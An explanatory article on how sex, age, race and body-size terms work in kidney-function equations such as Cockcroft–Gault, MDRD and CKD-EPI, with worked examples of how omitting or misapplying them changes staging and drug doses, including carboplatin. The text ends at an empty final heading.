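# Demographic factors in clinical equations and the risk of leaving them out

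## What clinical equations estimate and why they ask about the patient

A clinical equation is a formula that uses facts a clinic can collect cheaply, such as a blood test result or blood pressure, to estimate something it cannot easily observe. This may be a current quantity, such as the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, or the chance of a future event, such as a stroke. Doctors use these estimates to diagnose disease, set drug doses and choose treatments. Many of the formulas also include demographic terms, which depend on the patient's sex, age, race or body size. Some of these terms are necessary for a correct answer, but medical bodies have withdrawn others, especially those for race.

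Kidney function is the most studied case. *Kidney function estimation equations* (Khader, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 50 published formulas for it, which together include examples of most of the ways a demographic term can work well or go wrong.

### Measured and estimated kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. No instrument can read it directly, so to obtain a measured GFR, staff inject a substance that leaves the body almost entirely through the kidneys' filters, such as the contrast agent iohexol, and track its disappearance from the blood. In *Impact of Muscle Mass on the Performance of Creatinine‐Based eGFR Equations*, Gaillard, Ould Rabah and colleagues (2025) studied 1,829 kidney transplant recipients at a Paris hospital, whose blood was sampled hourly from two to five hours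 after the injection. Repeat measurements can differ. KDIGO (2024), the international body that writes kidney guidelines, estimates that about nine in ten fall within 15% of the first.

Few clinics can do this for every patient, so they estimate instead, usually from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Muscle releases creatinine at a steady pace, and the kidneys remove it, mostly by filtration. Once the two processes balance, the level in the blood depends on both:

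GFR ≈ creatinine produced per minute ÷ creatinine concentration in the blood

If a man produces 1 mg of creatinine per minute and his blood contains 1 mg per decilitre (0.01 mg per millilitre), his kidneys must be clearing about 100 millilitres of blood per minute (mL/min). A woman with less muscle who produces 0.7 mg per minute and has the same blood result clears only about 70 mL/min. Clearance is creatinine production divided by blood concentration. A routine blood test measures only the concentration, so the equation has to estimate production from what the clinic knows about the patient. Gaillard and colleagues call creatinine equations "implicit estimators of muscle mass" that use only gender and age.

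The number that comes out is the estimated GFR, or eGFR. Laboratories report it per 1.73 square metres of body surface area (BSA), so that large and small people share one scale. KDIGO sorts the values into stages:

| Stage | GFR (mL/min per 1.73 m²) | Description |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 90 or more | Normal or high |
| G2 | 60–89 | Slightly reduced |
| G3a | 45–59 | Slightly to moderately reduced |
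| G3b | 30–44 | Moderately to severely reduced |
| G4 | 15–29 | Severely reduced |
| G5 | Below 15 | Kidney failure |

A GFR below 60 that lasts at least three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease. At a GFR of 60 or above (stages G1 and G2), the diagnosis requires other evidence of kidney damage, such as albumin in the urine. A demographic term worth only a few units can therefore determine whether a person with an eGFR near 60 is diagnosed.

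### How researchers judge an estimate

Researchers test an equation by measuring GFR in a large group of people and comparing the results with the eGFR calculated for the same people. Median bias is the middle value of the differences, and it shows whether the equation runs high or low for the group. KDIGO regards a bias under 5 mL/min per 1.73 m² as small and one over 10 as large. The sign of the bias is defined differently in different papers. KDIGO subtracts the measured value from the estimate. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) subtract the estimate from the measured value, so a positive bias in their tables means the estimate is too low.

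An equation can have no bias and still be far off for individuals, so researchers also report P30, the share of estimates that fall within 30% of the measured GFR. KDIGO treats a P30 of 90% or more as optimal and one below 80% as poor. The 30% margin is wide enough that, at a measured GFR of 60, any estimate from 42 (stage G3b) to 78 (stage G2) falls within it. Even an equation with an optimal P30 can be off by more than 30% for up to one patient in ten.

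The equivalent test for predicted risks is calibration, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe as the agreement between the estimated and observed number of events. If a formula gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should go on to have the event. A formula can rank patients in the right order and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite two British models of heart disease risk that ranked people almost equally well. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206. For demographic terms, calibration matters within each group, because an overestimate in one group and an underestimate in another can cancel out in the total.

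### Four forms of a demographic term

The simplest way to include a demographic factor in an equation is to multiply by a constant. The Cockcroft–Gault formula of 1976 estimates creatinine clearance, which is close to GFR, as (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), then multiplies the result by 0.85 for women. For a 60-year-old weighing 72 kg with a creatinine of 1 mg/dL, it gives 80 mL/min for a man and 68 for a woman. Tufts Medicine's *estimating equations* page advises against the formula, but doctors still often use it for drug dosing.

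A constant that changes by group is easier to miss. The current standard equation in the United States is CKD-EPI 2021, named after the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, which developed it. According to *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from NIDDK, the US government's kidney research institute, the user first divides creatinine by 0.7 for a woman or 0.9 for a man, and at the end multiplies by 1.012 for a woman. The final multiplier is the more obvious sex adjustment, but it changes the estimate by only about 1%. Using 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises a woman's estimate by about 35% if her creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL.

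Risk scores usually add up points for each risk factor. Doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and female sex adds one point. The evidence for that point dates from the early 2000s, according to *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*. The point affects treatment only for the minority of patients whose score it raises to the treatment threshold.

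Some developers write a separate equation for each group. Khader and colleagues reproduce the Salazar–Corcoran pair of 1988, in which almost every number differs between men and women. For a 50-year-old who is 1.70 m tall, weighs 100 kg and has a creatinine of 1 mg/dL, the male equation gives 108 mL/min and the female one 91. A user can't forget a sex factor here but can still pick the wrong equation. The difference between one equation with a factor and separate equations is partly notation. For example, NIDDK prints CKD-EPI 2021 both as a single formula and as four, two for each sex.

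### Conversions and stand-ins

Unlike terms for sex or race, terms for body size often convert between units. Someone with an eGFR of 60 mL/min per 1.73 m² and a BSA of 2.0 m² has an actual filtration rate of 60 × 2.0 ÷ 1.73, or about 69 mL/min. This conversion follows from the definition of the unit, so new evidence about patients could not make it unnecessary.

Sex in a creatinine equation stands in for unmeasured factors, chiefly muscle mass. It works on average but misleads for people whose muscle mass is unusual for their sex and age. Gaillard and colleagues could estimate the size of this error in transplant recipients because they had also measured creatinine excretion, a fair gauge of muscle mass. Among the third of patients with the least muscle for their sex, CKD-EPI 2021 overestimated GFR by a median of 7.5 units, with a P30 of 66.7%. Among the third with the most, it underestimated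 GFR by a median of 1.5 units, with a P30 of 88.2%. The effect is probably milder in the general population, because dialysis, surgery and steroid drugs all affect transplant recipients' muscle. But it is not limited to one hospital. *How unmeasured muscle mass affects estimated GFR and diagnostic inaccuracy* reports that, in 137 other transplant recipients, each additional 10 kg of lean mass falsely lowered eGFR by 5.9 mL/min.

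A better measurement can make a demographic stand-in unnecessary. Cystatin C, a blood protein that also tracks filtration, depends less on muscle than creatinine does, and KDIGO lists a European equation based on it that needs neither sex nor race. Race was always the most doubtful of these stand-ins. KDIGO advises against using it for eGFR partly because racial categories, unlike age or sex, vary between countries and over time.

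Weight in the Cockcroft–Gault formula both helps predict how much creatinine a person makes and scales the result to that person's size. Because fat adds weight but very little creatinine, Khader and colleagues warn that the formula can overestimate kidney function in people with obesity.

### Why a term cannot simply be deleted

Statisticians fit all the numbers in an equation together, so each one is correct only in combination with the others. Deleting a doubtful demographic multiplier leaves a formula that describes whichever group had no multiplier, rather than people in general.

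Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the same blood result means a true GFR of 60 in group A and 72 in group B. The original equation gives 60 and multiplies it by 1.2 for members of group B. This factor can be removed by dropping it or by refitting the equation. Dropping it means deleting the 1.2 and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged. Refitting means re-estimating the whole equation from the data without a group term, in which case the best single answer for both groups is 66, the average of 60 and 72.

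| Equation | Group A (true value 60) | Group B (true value 72) |
|---|---|---|
| With the factor of 1.2 | 60, correct | 72, correct |
| Factor dropped | 60, correct | 60, which is 12 too low |
| Refitted without the factor | 66, which is 6 too high | 66, which is 6 too low |

Dropping the factor puts the whole error on group B, while refitting the equation splits the error between the groups. Either way, the errors for the two groups differ by 12, because the blood result alone does not distinguish members of A from members of B. The refitted equation is calibrated for the two groups together, with an estimate of 66 against a true average of 66, but it is 6 too high for A and 6 too low for B. The split depends on the proportion of each group in the data. If group A made up 90% of the patients, refitting would give 61.2, which is 1.2 too high for A and 10.8 too low for B.

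Real data show much the same pattern. The CKD-EPI 2009 equation multiplied its estimate by 1.159 for patients recorded as Black, and some American institutions responded to criticism of this race coefficient by deleting it. Inker and colleagues tested the equations in 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 579 of them Black. With the coefficient, the equation overestimated GFR by 3.7 units for Black participants and 0.5 for everyone else. Without it, the equation underestimated GFR by 7.1 units for Black participants, while the error for everyone else stayed the same. The refitted version, which became CKD-EPI 2021, underestimated GFR by 3.6 units for Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 for everyone else. The gap between the groups was 7.6 units whether the coefficient was deleted or the equation refitted. P30 stayed between 85% and 90% for both groups under all of these equations,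 so anyone who looked at P30 alone would have noticed very little.

Inker and colleagues then varied the share of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100%. This changed the size of the error in each group but not the difference between the groups, as expected from the arithmetic of A and B. They still preferred refitting the equation to dropping the term, because refitting averages the observed differences over everyone and may be more equitable. Refitting also changed the rest of the equation, including the multiplier for women, which went from 1.018 to 1.012. The new values can't be worked out from the old formula, so a user who has only the formula can drop a term but cannot refit.

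### Two opposite errors

A calculator, whether a web page, hospital software or a language model, can give a plausible but wrong answer by leaving out a term that is still current or applying one that has been removed from the equation. Without the sex term, the 60-year-old woman in the Cockcroft–Gault example gets 80 mL/min instead of 68, and perhaps a larger dose of a drug than her kidneys can clear. A Black patient with a CKD-EPI 2021 result of 55 meets the threshold for chronic kidney disease if the result persists, but multiplying by the old race coefficient of 1.159 raises the figure to 64, which does not meet the threshold.

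Whether a demographic term is accepted depends on the equation, the place and the date, so general rules such as "always adjust" or "never adjust" do not help. KDIGO records that some countries kept CKD-EPI 2009 but use its non-Black version for everyone. The sex point in the stroke score is in transition. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* quotes the 2024 European cardiology guidelines, which favour a version without the point, partly because including gender "complicates clinical practice". For eGFR, NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* asks laboratories to identify clearly which equation produced each result, because switching equations can hide a real change in a patient's kidneys.

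## Sex and age terms in kidney function equations

Cockcroft–Gault, MDRD and the two versions of CKD-EPI all use age and sex to estimate how much creatinine a patient makes, but they apply the adjustment in different places, so the same mistake causes a larger error in some formulas than in others. One example is a 60-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg, is 160 cm tall and has a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL.

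### Cockcroft–Gault

Donald Cockcroft and Henry Gault started with 534 consecutive patients whose creatinine clearance doctors had measured at least twice, using 24-hour urine collections. They excluded people with unstable or incomplete results, which left 249 patients aged 18 to 92. They plotted these patients' daily creatinine excretion per kilogram of body weight against age and fitted a straight line. The published formula implies that this line is 28 − 0.2 × age, in milligrams per kilogram per day.

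At age 60, estimated creatinine production is 16 mg per kilogram a day. For someone who weighs 60 kg, that is 960 mg a day, or 0.67 mg a minute. Each millilitre of this woman's blood contains 0.012 mg of creatinine, so a clearance of about 56 mL/min would balance production. The factor of 0.85 for women lowers the estimate to 47 mL/min.

Men made up 96% of Cockcroft and Gault's original 534 patients, leaving about 20 women. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* describes the final 249 as all white men, although *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) calls their race "undescribed". Cockcroft and Gault could not fit a factor for women from this group and, according to Mohottige and colleagues, relied on earlier work in which women had less creatinine than men in both blood and urine. The National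 Kidney Foundation calls the resulting factor "estimated rather than scientifically quantified".

Later measurements have roughly supported the Cockcroft–Gault equation's 0.85 factor for women, which began as a guess. *Establishment of creatinine clearance reference values for older women* estimated the factor from measured clearances at 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.86). Wright et al., in *Estimation of glomerular filtration rate in cancer patients*, found that a typical woman's GFR was 77–85% of a typical man's, though they called the Cockcroft–Gault correction arbitrary. These studies cover only older women and cancer patients, but doctors often do this calculation for both groups.

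Other parts of the formula have become more outdated. According to the National Kidney Foundation, most laboratories had standardised their creatinine tests by 2011, which lowered the average result by 12%. A lower creatinine means a higher estimated clearance, so the formula now gives values about 14% above those drug companies used to write their older dosing rules. Omitting the 0.85 factor for women raises the estimate by another 18%.

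Sex can enter a second time, through weight. For a patient of normal weight, the medical calculator website MDCalc bases its main result on ideal body weight instead of actual weight. The usual formula for ideal weight starts from 45.5 kg for women and 50 kg for men, giving 52 kg for this woman and 57 kg for a man of her height. Her clearance is then 41 mL/min with both female terms and 53 mL/min with neither.

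Doctors still need the formula because drug labels refer to it. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* calls its role paradoxical, since experts no longer recommend it for routine estimates of kidney function. The National Kidney Foundation wants dosing to move to eGFR, converted to the patient's own body size, and in 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended eGFR for new studies of how kidney disease affects a drug. Older labels remain in force, including the American label for rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots. It sets the daily dose in atrial fibrillation at 20 mg if creatinine clearance is above 50 mL/min and 15 mg if it is 50 or less. Under that label, the woman in the example should get 15 mg, but a calculator that left out the 0.85 would give her dose as 20 mg.

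### MDRD

The Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study, a trial of low-protein diets, gave researchers measured GFRs for a large number of women, which Cockcroft and Gault had lacked. Pierre, Marzinke and colleagues report in *AACC/NKF Guidance Document on Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that 645 of the 1,628 participants, all of whom had chronic kidney disease, were women. The investigators considered 16 variables and chose among them by stepwise regression, which adds or removes variables one at a time according to whether they improve the fit. Mohottige and colleagues report that the investigators fitted the equation to 1,070 patients and tested it on the other 558.

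The 1999 equation multiplied a woman's result by 0.762. A simpler version, published in 2000, left out two blood tests, urea and albumin, and the factor became 0.742. Presumably the two tests had accounted for a little of the difference between the sexes. Without its race coefficient, the current form is:

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female)

For the 60-year-old woman this gives 46, or 62 if the user forgets the 0.742. The MDRD and Cockcroft–Gault sex factors are not interchangeable. Cockcroft–Gault already includes weight, so its 0.85 covers only the difference in creatinine made per kilogram. MDRD has no weight term, so its factor must also allow for women being lighter on average, which is why it is further from 1.

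### CKD-EPI

MDRD underestimates GFR in people with healthy kidneys, which is unsurprising for an equation fitted only to patients with kidney disease. The CKD-EPI researchers pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, 3,606 of them women, and included people who had come forward as kidney donors. They modelled the logarithm of GFR, which turns each fitted term into a multiplier. GFR fell steeply as creatinine rose at higher levels and only gently at low ones, so they bent the line at 0.7 mg/dL for women and 0.9 mg/dL for men. In 2021 they refitted the equation to the same data without race:

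Creatinine above κ: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ κ)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Creatinine of κ or less: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ κ)^α × 0.9938^age

For a woman, the user then multiplies the result by 1.012. Creatinine is in mg/dL. For women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241, and for men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.302. The woman's creatinine is above both values of κ, so the first line applies whichever constants the user picks:

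| Step | Female constants | Male constants |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine ÷ κ | 1.2 ÷ 0.7 = 1.714 | 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.333 |
| Raise to the power −1.200 | 0.524 | 0.708 |
| Multiply by 142 | 74.4 | 100.5 |
| Multiply by 0.9938^60, or 0.689 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| Multiply by 1.012 | 51.8 | – |

The female κ lowers her estimate by 26%, and the 1.012 multiplier raises it by 1%. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.000 to 1.023, so the multiplier is barely distinguishable from no adjustment. Together, κ and the multiplier make her estimate 0.749 times a man's, close to the 0.742 in the MDRD equation.

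This ratio holds only when creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL or more. At 0.7, a woman's estimate is 6% below a man's at the same age. *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* gives a gap between the sexes of about 30 units when eGFR is above 90 and about 4 when it is below 30. The 30-unit gap fits 30-year-olds with a creatinine of 0.9, but at 0.7 their gap is only 8.

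### What each error changes

| Error | Correct value | Value with the error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2021 with 1.012 left out | 52 | 51 | None: both are stage G3a |
| CKD-EPI 2021 with all male constants | 52 | 69 | Stage G3a becomes G2 |
| MDRD with 0.742 left out | 46 | 62 | Stage G3a becomes G2 |
| Cockcroft–Gault with 0.85 left out | 47 mL/min | 56 mL/min | Rivaroxaban 20 mg instead of 15 mg |

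An eGFR that stays at 52 is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease, but an eGFR of 69 is not enough on its own. KDIGO advises doctors to test urine albumin as well as estimate GFR in anyone at risk, which might still catch the disease. If a woman's eGFR were reported as 69 instead of 52 and her albumin were normal, neither result would prompt further testing.

Sex alone can change a patient's GFR stage over a fairly wide range of creatinine results. At age 60, a woman's eGFR falls below 60 at a creatinine of 1.07 mg/dL, while a man's stays at 60 or above up to 1.35 mg/dL.

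At higher creatinine levels, the choice of male or female constants can affect drug decisions. The FDA advises against the diabetes drug metformin at an eGFR below 30 and urges caution between 30 and 45, according to Rungkitwattanakul, Chaijamorn and colleagues (2022), in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. With a creatinine of 1.5, the woman's eGFR would be 40, inside the caution range, but the male constants give 53. With a creatinine of 2.0, her eGFR would be 28, but the male constants give 38. She would then keep taking a drug she should stop and miss the referral to a kidney specialist that American doctors usually make below 30.

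### Age

The age term changes this woman's result more than the sex term does. Without 0.9938^60, her eGFR would be 75. The term adjusts for lower creatinine production with age, not for kidneys wearing out. An older person usually has less muscle and makes less creatinine, so if her blood level matches a younger person's, her kidneys must be clearing less.

The equations disagree about how much to take off. For the same woman at other ages, with weight and creatinine unchanged, they give:

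| Equation | Age 30 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft–Gault (mL/min) | 65 | 47 | 35 |
| MDRD | 53 | 46 | 43 |
| CKD-EPI 2009 | 61 | 49 | 43 |
| CKD-EPI 2021 | 62 | 52 | 46 |

The Cockcroft–Gault estimate falls by the same amount with each year of age, so the percentage drop per decade grows as people get older. Between 60 and 80, the estimate falls by a quarter. The CKD-EPI 2021 estimate falls by 6% per decade at any age. In the cancer patients Wright et al. studied, a ten-year difference from the median age of 57 changed GFR by about 8%, compared with 12% in Cockcroft–Gault and 6% in CKD-EPI 2021.

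Both CKD-EPI equations matter most for the oldest patients, but only 41 of the 8,254 people whose data were used to develop them were over 80. An estimate for an 85-year-old therefore depends almost entirely on an age slope fitted to data from younger people.

Many pharmacists add their own age adjustment to Cockcroft–Gault. When an older patient has an unusually low creatinine, they raise it to a minimum value before calculating, and some hospital software does this automatically. The minimum varies from one user to the next. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 0.6 mg/dL, rounding up to 1.0 cuts the estimate from 59 mL/min to 35. The National Kidney Foundation says there is clear evidence against the practice.

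### How much the terms vary between studies

The published constants are averages over very different groups of people. Fino, Haaland and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the CKD-EPI data, which cover 13,391 people in 26 studies, in *Study variation in estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR) from serum creatinine*. Their model lets the terms vary by study. The multiplier for women ranged from 0.85 to 1.08 across studies, compared with the published value of 1.012.

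The creatinine slope, through which κ has its effect, varied too. Above the bend, it averaged −1.139 in studies that recruited people with kidney disease, close to the published −1.200, and −0.633 in the others. If κ stays at 0.7 and 0.9, women's estimates would be about 25% below men's in the kidney disease studies and about 15% below in the rest. The standard sex adjustment may therefore be too large for people with healthy kidneys, though the slopes also reflect how each study chose its participants.

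Fino and colleagues still defend the pooled equation. Their team includes developers of CKD-EPI, but they tested it fairly, fitting the model to all studies except one and predicting GFR in the one left out. Pooled equations performed well in new studies, while equations from single studies made much larger errors in other studies. A hospital that fitted its own sex term to a few hundred local patients would probably do worse than one that used the published value.

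### People with unusual muscle mass

Suppose the 60-year-old woman lifts weights and makes as much creatinine as an average man her age. Her true GFR is then closer to 69, and the laboratory's estimate of 52 wrongly suggests kidney disease. The opposite error is more dangerous because it can hide kidney disease. A 60-year-old man who has lost muscle through long illness may make only as much creatinine as an average woman his age, so the laboratory reports 69 when his true GFR is about 52.

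Khader and colleagues list conditions in which doctors should distrust a creatinine estimate, including muscular dystrophy, amputation, malnutrition, cirrhosis, heart failure, and high-protein or vegetarian diets. A cystatin C test is the usual next step.

Muscle may also affect the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). *Lean mass modulates glomerular filtration rate in males* (2021) measured GFR in men of ordinary build, very muscular men and men with a lot of body fat, and concluded that lean mass affects it. If so, a muscular patient with high creatinine may also have a higher GFR, and a correction for muscle would have to allow for both effects.

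### Transgender patients

Hormone therapy changes a patient's muscle mass, but the sex on their medical record stays the same unless they change it. *Understanding the Role of Sex Hormones in Cardiovascular Kidney Metabolic Syndrome* reports that after 12 months creatinine rose by 0.15 mg/dL in transgender men taking testosterone and fell by 0.09 mg/dL in transgender women taking oestrogen.

The effect on eGFR can be large. Suppose a 30-year-old transgender man's creatinine rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on testosterone. His eGFR before treatment was 102 with the female constants. It is now 83 with the female constants and 110 with the male ones. If his kidneys have not changed, neither set is right, and the true figure lies between the two results. *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* warns that doctors may overestimate kidney disease in such patients.

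It is unclear whether feminising and masculinising hormones change kidney function itself. Cystatin C shifts in the same directions as creatinine. According to *Embracing sex-specific differences in engineered kidney models*, an equation with no sex term converts the shifts in cystatin C into a gain of 7 units of eGFR on feminising hormones and a loss of 6 on masculinising ones. Either the hormones affect filtration or they affect both markers independently of it. Direct measurements of GFR could separate these explanations, but they are scarce. A study in Amsterdam and Colorado measured GFR with iohexol in 44 people, but none had kidney disease and follow-up lasted only three months, so it could not show which constants suit a patient whose kidneys are failing.

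Laboratories have had to choose a policy anyway. *ADLM guidance document on incorporating gender diversity in pathology and laboratory medicine* (Thomas, Winston-McPherson and colleagues, 2026) covers people who have taken hormones for at least six months. For creatinine, it recommends the male reference range for transgender men, whose levels rise, and also for transgender women, whose levels it regards as unchanged. This advice follows gender identity for transgender men and sex assigned at birth for transgender women, so no single field on a form would produce it. For cystatin C, the guidance follows gender identity for both groups. It describes the effect of hormones on eGFR as variable. Clinical Laboratory News notes that the advice leaves out several groups, including adolescents, people early in transition and nonbinary people who take no hormones.

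Pierre and colleagues recommend a simpler rule of calculating and reporting eGFR with both the male and the female constants. The records system at Yale New Haven Health, an American hospital group, now shows "eGFR male" and "eGFR female" for transgender and gender-diverse patients. Its radiologists had raised the problem because they need an eGFR to judge whether contrast dye could harm a patient's kidneys.

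Two estimates of kidney function are useful when both lead to the same decision. A patient with values of 52 and 69 is above the metformin limits either way, so the doctor can prescribe without knowing which is more accurate. But the same values fall on either side of the threshold for chronic kidney disease, so diagnosing it requires a better test. Collister, Saad and colleagues (2021), in *Response to "Assessment of Renal Function in Transgender Patients With Kidney Disease"*, agree that a measured GFR is necessary when a decision depends on precision. They add that clinics cannot repeat it at every visit, and that 24-hour urine collections are often inaccurate even in specialist hospitals.

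### The case for and against a binary sex input

The main argument for keeping sex in the equation is that leaving it out would cause large errors. Using the male constants for everyone would raise estimates by a third for women with a creatinine above 0.9. Refitting the equation without sex, using equal numbers of men and women, would give a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2 an estimate of about 60, which is too high for the average woman and too low for the average man. Sex is also already on every record and costs nothing to collect.

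The objections concern the sex listed in the medical record. The equations use sex as a guide to muscle mass, but hospital software usually supplies legal sex, which Thomas and colleagues define as the designation on official documents. People can change their legal sex, under rules that vary from place to place. If the 60-year-old patient were a transgender man who changed his, his eGFR could rise from 52 to 69 with no change in his blood or kidneys. A binary sex term also has no value for intersex people, whose bodies fit neither category. The consequences extend beyond treatment to disability assessment, and the National Academies' *Sex and Gender Identification and Implications for Disability Evaluation* (2024) devotes a chapter to how kidney disease criteria apply to these groups.

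The sex term may also be inaccurate for women in general. Pierre and colleagues cite American figures showing that chronic kidney disease is more common in women (15.4%) than in men (12.6%), yet men are 64.6% more likely to reach kidney failure. Kidney disease may progress faster in men, but the equations could also produce this pattern by slightly underestimating kidney function in women, which would give some healthy women a diagnosis. Prevalence figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

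Replacing sex with a better variable has proved difficult. The CKD-EPI researchers tried adding weight in 2009 and found no substantial improvement. One of the Swedish Lund–Malmö equations, reproduced by Khader and colleagues, uses lean body mass and has no sex term. But clinics seldom measure lean mass and usually estimate it from height and weight, with separate formulas for men and women.

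## Body surface area in kidney function and drug doses

Height and weight are also enough to estimate body surface area (BSA), and laboratories report GFR relative to BSA. The 60-year-old woman in the earlier examples (160 cm, 60 kg) had a CKD-EPI 2021 result of 51.8 mL/min per 1.73 m². This indexed value is the rate she would have if her BSA were 1.73 m² and her kidneys filtered just as well for her size. Doctors need the indexed value to stage kidney disease, but to choose a drug dose they usually need the absolute rate in mL/min, which the common equations do not give directly.

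### The origin of 1.73 square metres

Eugene Du Bois, a physiologist, and his cousin Delafield, an engineer, published the most widely used BSA formula in 1916. Mohamed, van Londen and colleagues (2026), in *Indexing for body surface area when assessing kidney function*, describe how they did it. The cousins wrapped nine people, one of them a child and one obese, in paper moulds. They cut the moulds flat, laid them on photographic paper in the sun, cut away the unexposed parts and calculated the area from the weight of the paper. They then fitted an equation to height in centimetres and weight in kilograms:

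BSA = 0.007184 × weight^0.425 × height^0.725

In 1987 Mosteller simplified a later formula so that doctors could use it on a pocket calculator:

BSA = √(height × weight ÷ 3600)

For the woman, 160 × 60 is 9,600. Dividing by 3,600 gives 2.67, and the square root is 1.63 m². The Du Bois formula gives 1.62.

The figure of 1.73 m² dates from 1928, when McIntosh and colleagues needed a standard body size to compare urea clearance in people of different sizes. They applied the Du Bois formula to insurance records of 25-year-old North Americans from 1885 to 1912. Later recalculation suggests the result should have been 1.72. Americans in their twenties now average about 1.92 m², but the standard has not changed, because any fixed number works as long as everyone uses it. Moving it to 1.92 would raise the woman's result from 52 to 57 with no change in her kidneys, and every diagnostic threshold would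 have to move too.

### Why laboratories index GFR

Larger bodies produce more waste and have larger kidneys to remove it. Mohamed and colleagues illustrate this across species. A mouse filters about 0.3 mL/min, a person 120 and an elephant 2,000, yet all three have similar creatinine levels. Per 1.73 m², their figures work out at about 75, 108 and 200. (The review prints 120 for the person, which is the rate before conversion.)

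The same reasoning explains why CKD-EPI needs no weight term. A large person makes more creatinine and also clears more, so the blood level depends little on body size. The equation therefore estimates kidney filtration relative to body size, which is the right quantity for staging. A patient with a BSA of 2.4 m² and an indexed eGFR of 51.8 is in stage G3a. The same patient's absolute GFR is about 72, and a doctor who looked that up in the KDIGO table would wrongly choose G2.

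Mohamed and colleagues give a more serious case, a large obese man with an eGFR of 8 whose 24-hour urine collection shows a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min. Some doctors would take the 25 as a reason to delay dialysis. But that figure isn't adjusted for his body size, and it includes creatinine that the kidney tubules secreted rather than filtered creatinine alone.

Indexed values also work better for choosing a kidney donor. Suppose a man who is 1.50 m tall and weighs 50 kg gives a kidney that filters 41 mL/min. Indexed to his body surface area, that is 50 mL/min per 1.73 m², but it is only 34 for a recipient who is 1.90 m tall and weighs 80 kg. Over time the kidney adapts to the larger body, and the recipient's indexed GFR rises towards 50. The best evidence for this comes from 293 living-donor transplants in which researchers measured GFR before donation and up to five years afterwards.

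### De-indexing

In general form, the conversion back to an absolute rate is:

GFR (mL/min) = indexed GFR × BSA ÷ 1.73

For the woman this is 51.8 × 1.63 ÷ 1.73, or 49 mL/min. Mohamed and colleagues consider the conversion important only for very small or very large people, and a change of 3 mL/min is well within the error of the estimate. It can still change a prescription. The rivaroxaban label's cut-off is a Cockcroft–Gault clearance of 50 mL/min, and comparing her figures with it would put her on the higher dose without the conversion and the lower dose with it.

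Body size matters much more at the extremes. An indexed eGFR of 51.8 mL/min/1.73 m² corresponds to 42 mL/min in someone with a BSA of 1.4 m² and to 72 mL/min in someone with a BSA of 2.4 m².

### The Calvert formula for carboplatin

GFR directly affects the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, because the dosing formula contains it. Doctors choose a target exposure, measured as the area under the curve (AUC) of free carboplatin concentration in the blood plasma over time, in mg/mL × min. The AUC equals the dose divided by clearance, the volume of plasma that the body clears of the drug each minute, so the dose is the target AUC multiplied by clearance.

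The kidneys do most of the clearing. About 71% of a dose leaves unchanged in the urine within 24 hours, according to Akgül, Chan and Manders (2022), in *Carboplatin dose calculations for patients with lung cancer*. Calvert, Newell and colleagues (1989), in *Carboplatin dosage*, found that clearance rose in a straight line with GFR in 18 patients, which gave them a first formula of AUC × (1.2 × GFR + 20). They tested it on another 31 patients over 40 courses of treatment. Measured exposure averaged 24% above the prediction, and they revised the formula to:

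Dose (mg) = target AUC × (GFR + 25)

The 25 stands for clearance by routes other than the kidneys. The formula takes a GFR in mL/min, because an AUC in mg/mL × min multiplied by a clearance in mL/min gives milligrams. With a GFR in mL/min per 1.73 m², the units do not reduce to milligrams, but a calculator will still give a plausible dose.

The table gives doses at a target AUC of 5, which Calvert and colleagues recommended for previously treated patients receiving carboplatin alone. All three patients have an indexed eGFR of 51.8.

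| BSA (m²) | Absolute GFR (mL/min) | Correct dose (mg) | Dose if GFR is left indexed (mg) | Dose if GFR is converted twice (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 42 | 335 | 384 | 295 |
| 1.73 | 52 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| 2.4 | 72 | 484 | 384 | 623 |

Without the conversion, the small patient gets 15% too much carboplatin and the large one 21% too little. Too much suppresses the bone marrow, and too little may fail to control the cancer.

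The last column shows the reverse error, converting a value that is already absolute. Cockcroft–Gault results and clearances from 24-hour urine collections are in mL/min, so neither needs the BSA factor. Software may also have de-indexed an eGFR before the doctor sees it. Converting any of these values overdoses the large patient by 29% and underdoses the small one by 12%.

Many hospitals cap the GFR used in the formula. Cancer Care Ontario's *CCO Drug Formulary* follows the FDA in capping it at 125 mL/min. This limits the dose to 750 mg at a target of 5, so the cap would not have prevented the 623 mg error.

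### Mixed units in published comparisons

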